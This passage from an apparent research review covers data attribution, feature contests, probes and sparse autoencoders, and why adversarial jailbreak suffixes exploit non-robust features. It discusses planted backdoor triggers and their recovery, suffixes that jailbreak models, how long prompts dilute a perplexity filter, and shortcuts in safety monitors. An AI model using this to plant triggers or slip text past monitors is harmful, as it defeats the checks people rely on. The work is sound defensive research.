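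In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's weights to make a generated text more likely and, separately, less likely, then check which training samples the model predicts better or worse. For a single small step of size η, the difference between the two adjusted models' errors on a sample is about 2η ∇L(z) · ∇L(z′), which is the influence formula without H.

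Attribution can also start from a part of the model. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern, back to training samples. When they retrained small Pythia models without the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, the heads formed later or more weakly. Removing random samples had little effect. Much of the influential text was highly repetitive, including XML and LaTeX code, and one sample was a meaningless four-letter fragment repeated many times.

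Text that means nothing to a reader can shape how a model works internally. In this case, the model gained a general ability to continue patterns, and the heads eventually formed even without those samples, so the text isn't a non-robust feature. Researchers could apply the same method to the attention heads that adversarial suffixes disrupt.

Planted triggers make good test cases because the experimenters know which training examples are responsible. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), a fine-tuned model showed a planted behaviour only when a trigger appeared in a certain kind of prompt. A gradient method scored 0.872 out of 1 at finding the responsible examples when the query was the model's preference for the planted answer, but only 0.481 when the query was the error on the whole response. Removing the 10% of examples ranked highest with the first query cut the trigger's success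 rate from 80.9% to about 5%. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) planted a trigger in 5% of 5,000 examples and found that gradient methods did poorly, while a method based on internal representations was almost perfect. With natural features, nobody knows in advance which method or query to trust, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method gives the answer they want.

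All of these methods have two limits. First, they score examples one at a time. Clarke and colleagues showed that clean examples can determine whether a model learns a trigger from poisoned ones, and concluded that individual examples are not a reliable guide to what a model learns. Second, *TuCo* (2025) notes that influence functions do not directly extend to models fine-tuned with online reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use to train chatbots.

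### Contests between features

When two features predict the same label, an experimenter can find out which one a model relies on more by training it on texts where the features always agree and then testing it on texts where they conflict. For example, the training texts could be Spanish computer code labeled X and English prose labeled Y. If the model then labels Spanish prose X, it is relying on the language, whereas if it chooses Y, it is relying on the difference between code and prose.

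In 2026, experimenters ran 1,326 such contests on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The 37 features included language, tone, lying and a planted random string. For each contest, they averaged the log-odds by which the model favoured feature A over feature B on the conflicting texts. These margins roughly fit

margin(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

where s is a single strength for each feature, much like a chess rating. Strengths worked out from the other pairs predicted the winner of a new pair 92.4% of the time. Language was among the strongest features, as was "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters. Lying and harmfulness were among the weakest.

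The ranking was similar in four other models, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.92, including OLMo-2-7B, which was pre-trained on a different corpus. This gives some support to the idea that separately trained models favour the same features, but it does not show why. The corpora may overlap, and the models have similar designs.

Contests measure a feature's strength, so a separate check is needed to tell whether the feature is non-robust. Leetspeak counts as non-robust because restoring the normal spelling removes the feature and leaves the meaning intact. Contests can only compare features that someone has thought of and can write texts for. They also train the model on perfect correlations, unlike most correlations in web text. Close contests are unreliable because in about 40% of near-ties, the trained model gave almost every text the same label.

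Researchers could test a fragment from an adversarial string by pairing it with a readable topic during training, then testing the model on examples where the two conflict, as in the fixed-replacement image experiment. If the model followed the fragment over the topic, that would show that it learns the fragment easily, but not that it had already learned it from the web.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

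A probe is trained on labelled examples and takes little compute, but it finds only the concept its builder labelled, and a neural network may use concepts that people do not. For example, researchers have found chess concepts in AlphaZero, a game-playing program, that do not appear in human games. This is a particular problem for detecting non-robust features, many of which are presumably patterns that nobody has noticed. A probe can also learn a spurious feature of its training examples, as the harmfulness probes did when they relied on telltale words.

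Sparse autoencoders learn features from unlabelled activations, so researchers do not have to choose a concept first. Each feature then gets a label, usually a summary of the texts that activate it. If neither people nor a labelling model can recognise what those texts have in common, the label will be vague or wrong.

The set of active features is also unstable. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) edited sentences while trying to preserve their meaning and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In their opening example, paraphrasing a request about growing a pathogen changed the most active features from ones about microbes to ones about workplace culture. The table gives the overlap for sparse autoencoders, averaged over layers, where overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

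| Model | One word replaced by a synonym | All content words replaced | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.37 means the lists share about 11 of 20 features, and 0.13 means about 5. Transcoders, related tools that approximate part of a layer's computation, were more stable than the autoencoder for GPT-2 but less stable for Gemma 2.

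Some of this instability comes from the model, not the tool. Ladner and Althoff found that 21% of the one-word edits changed the model's next-token prediction. Some of the edits may also have changed the meaning, since WordNet, the dictionary they used, lists synonyms for every sense of a word. Retraining GPT-2's autoencoder made it match the model more closely on edited text, but they could guarantee survival under the edits for only two or three of the top 20 features.

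The same instability could help find non-robust features. An internal feature is non-robust if it helps predict the next token but switches off when a synonym replaces a word, provided that people agree the meaning is unchanged and that the model, not just the autoencoder, has stopped using the feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, an abstract from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that work on model internals has uncovered non-robust shortcuts in safety classifiers.

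### Strange strings and the features behind them

Adversarial strings are much easier to detect than to explain. A perplexity filter runs a prompt through a language model, computes the average prediction error per token, and rejects the prompt if the average is too high. Suppose ordinary text averages 4 bits per token and a 20-token adversarial suffix averages 14. If the suffix follows a 20-token request, the whole prompt averages 9 bits, a perplexity of 512, compared with 16 for the request alone. If it follows a 100-token request, the average is only about 5.7 bits, a perplexity of about 51. Filters can avoid this dilution by scoring short stretches of the prompt separately.

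A perplexity filter measures how unusual a string is, which doesn't reliably indicate whether it contains non-robust features. Random tokens have very high perplexity but don't make a model comply. A long row of hyphens has low perplexity but could still be a non-robust feature of some kind of page. "Nobody", the word that made the SNLI models fail, is ordinary English. A filter would also flag harmless text, such as the compressed documents of Zhu and colleagues.

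Another defence, which *TuCo* mentions, randomly changes characters in a prompt and combines the model's responses to the different versions. It relies on most adversarial strings being fragile. But a string can be fragile because it exploits a bug or because it depends on an exact sequence from the training data, and the defence does not distinguish between the two.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) draws a more relevant distinction, between data-specific and model-specific prompts. A prompt is data-specific if it is likely to elicit harmful responses under the distribution that the training data come from, and model-specific if it does so only for an individual model. Data-specific prompts should transfer. The paper classifies GCG suffixes as model-specific, which is too sweeping because some of them do transfer. The formula also uses the joint probability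 of the prompt and the response, so a string of noise gets a low score under every model because it is improbable text, however effectively it elicits harmful responses.

Searching for strings that successfully attack a model does not reliably reveal what the model has learned either. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested ways of recovering planted triggers from models when the training data are not available. Three gradient-based search methods never found the trigger and instead returned generic adversarial suffixes that jailbroke the model. Testing candidate strings one by one and ranking them by success did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor worked. The gradient-based searches therefore missed a meaningless predictive string that these models had certainly learned. This may be because gradients give little guidance towards an exact token sequence, so the result does not rule out that adversarial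 suffixes use other learned features. It does mean that the strings such a search returns are a poor sample of the features in a model.
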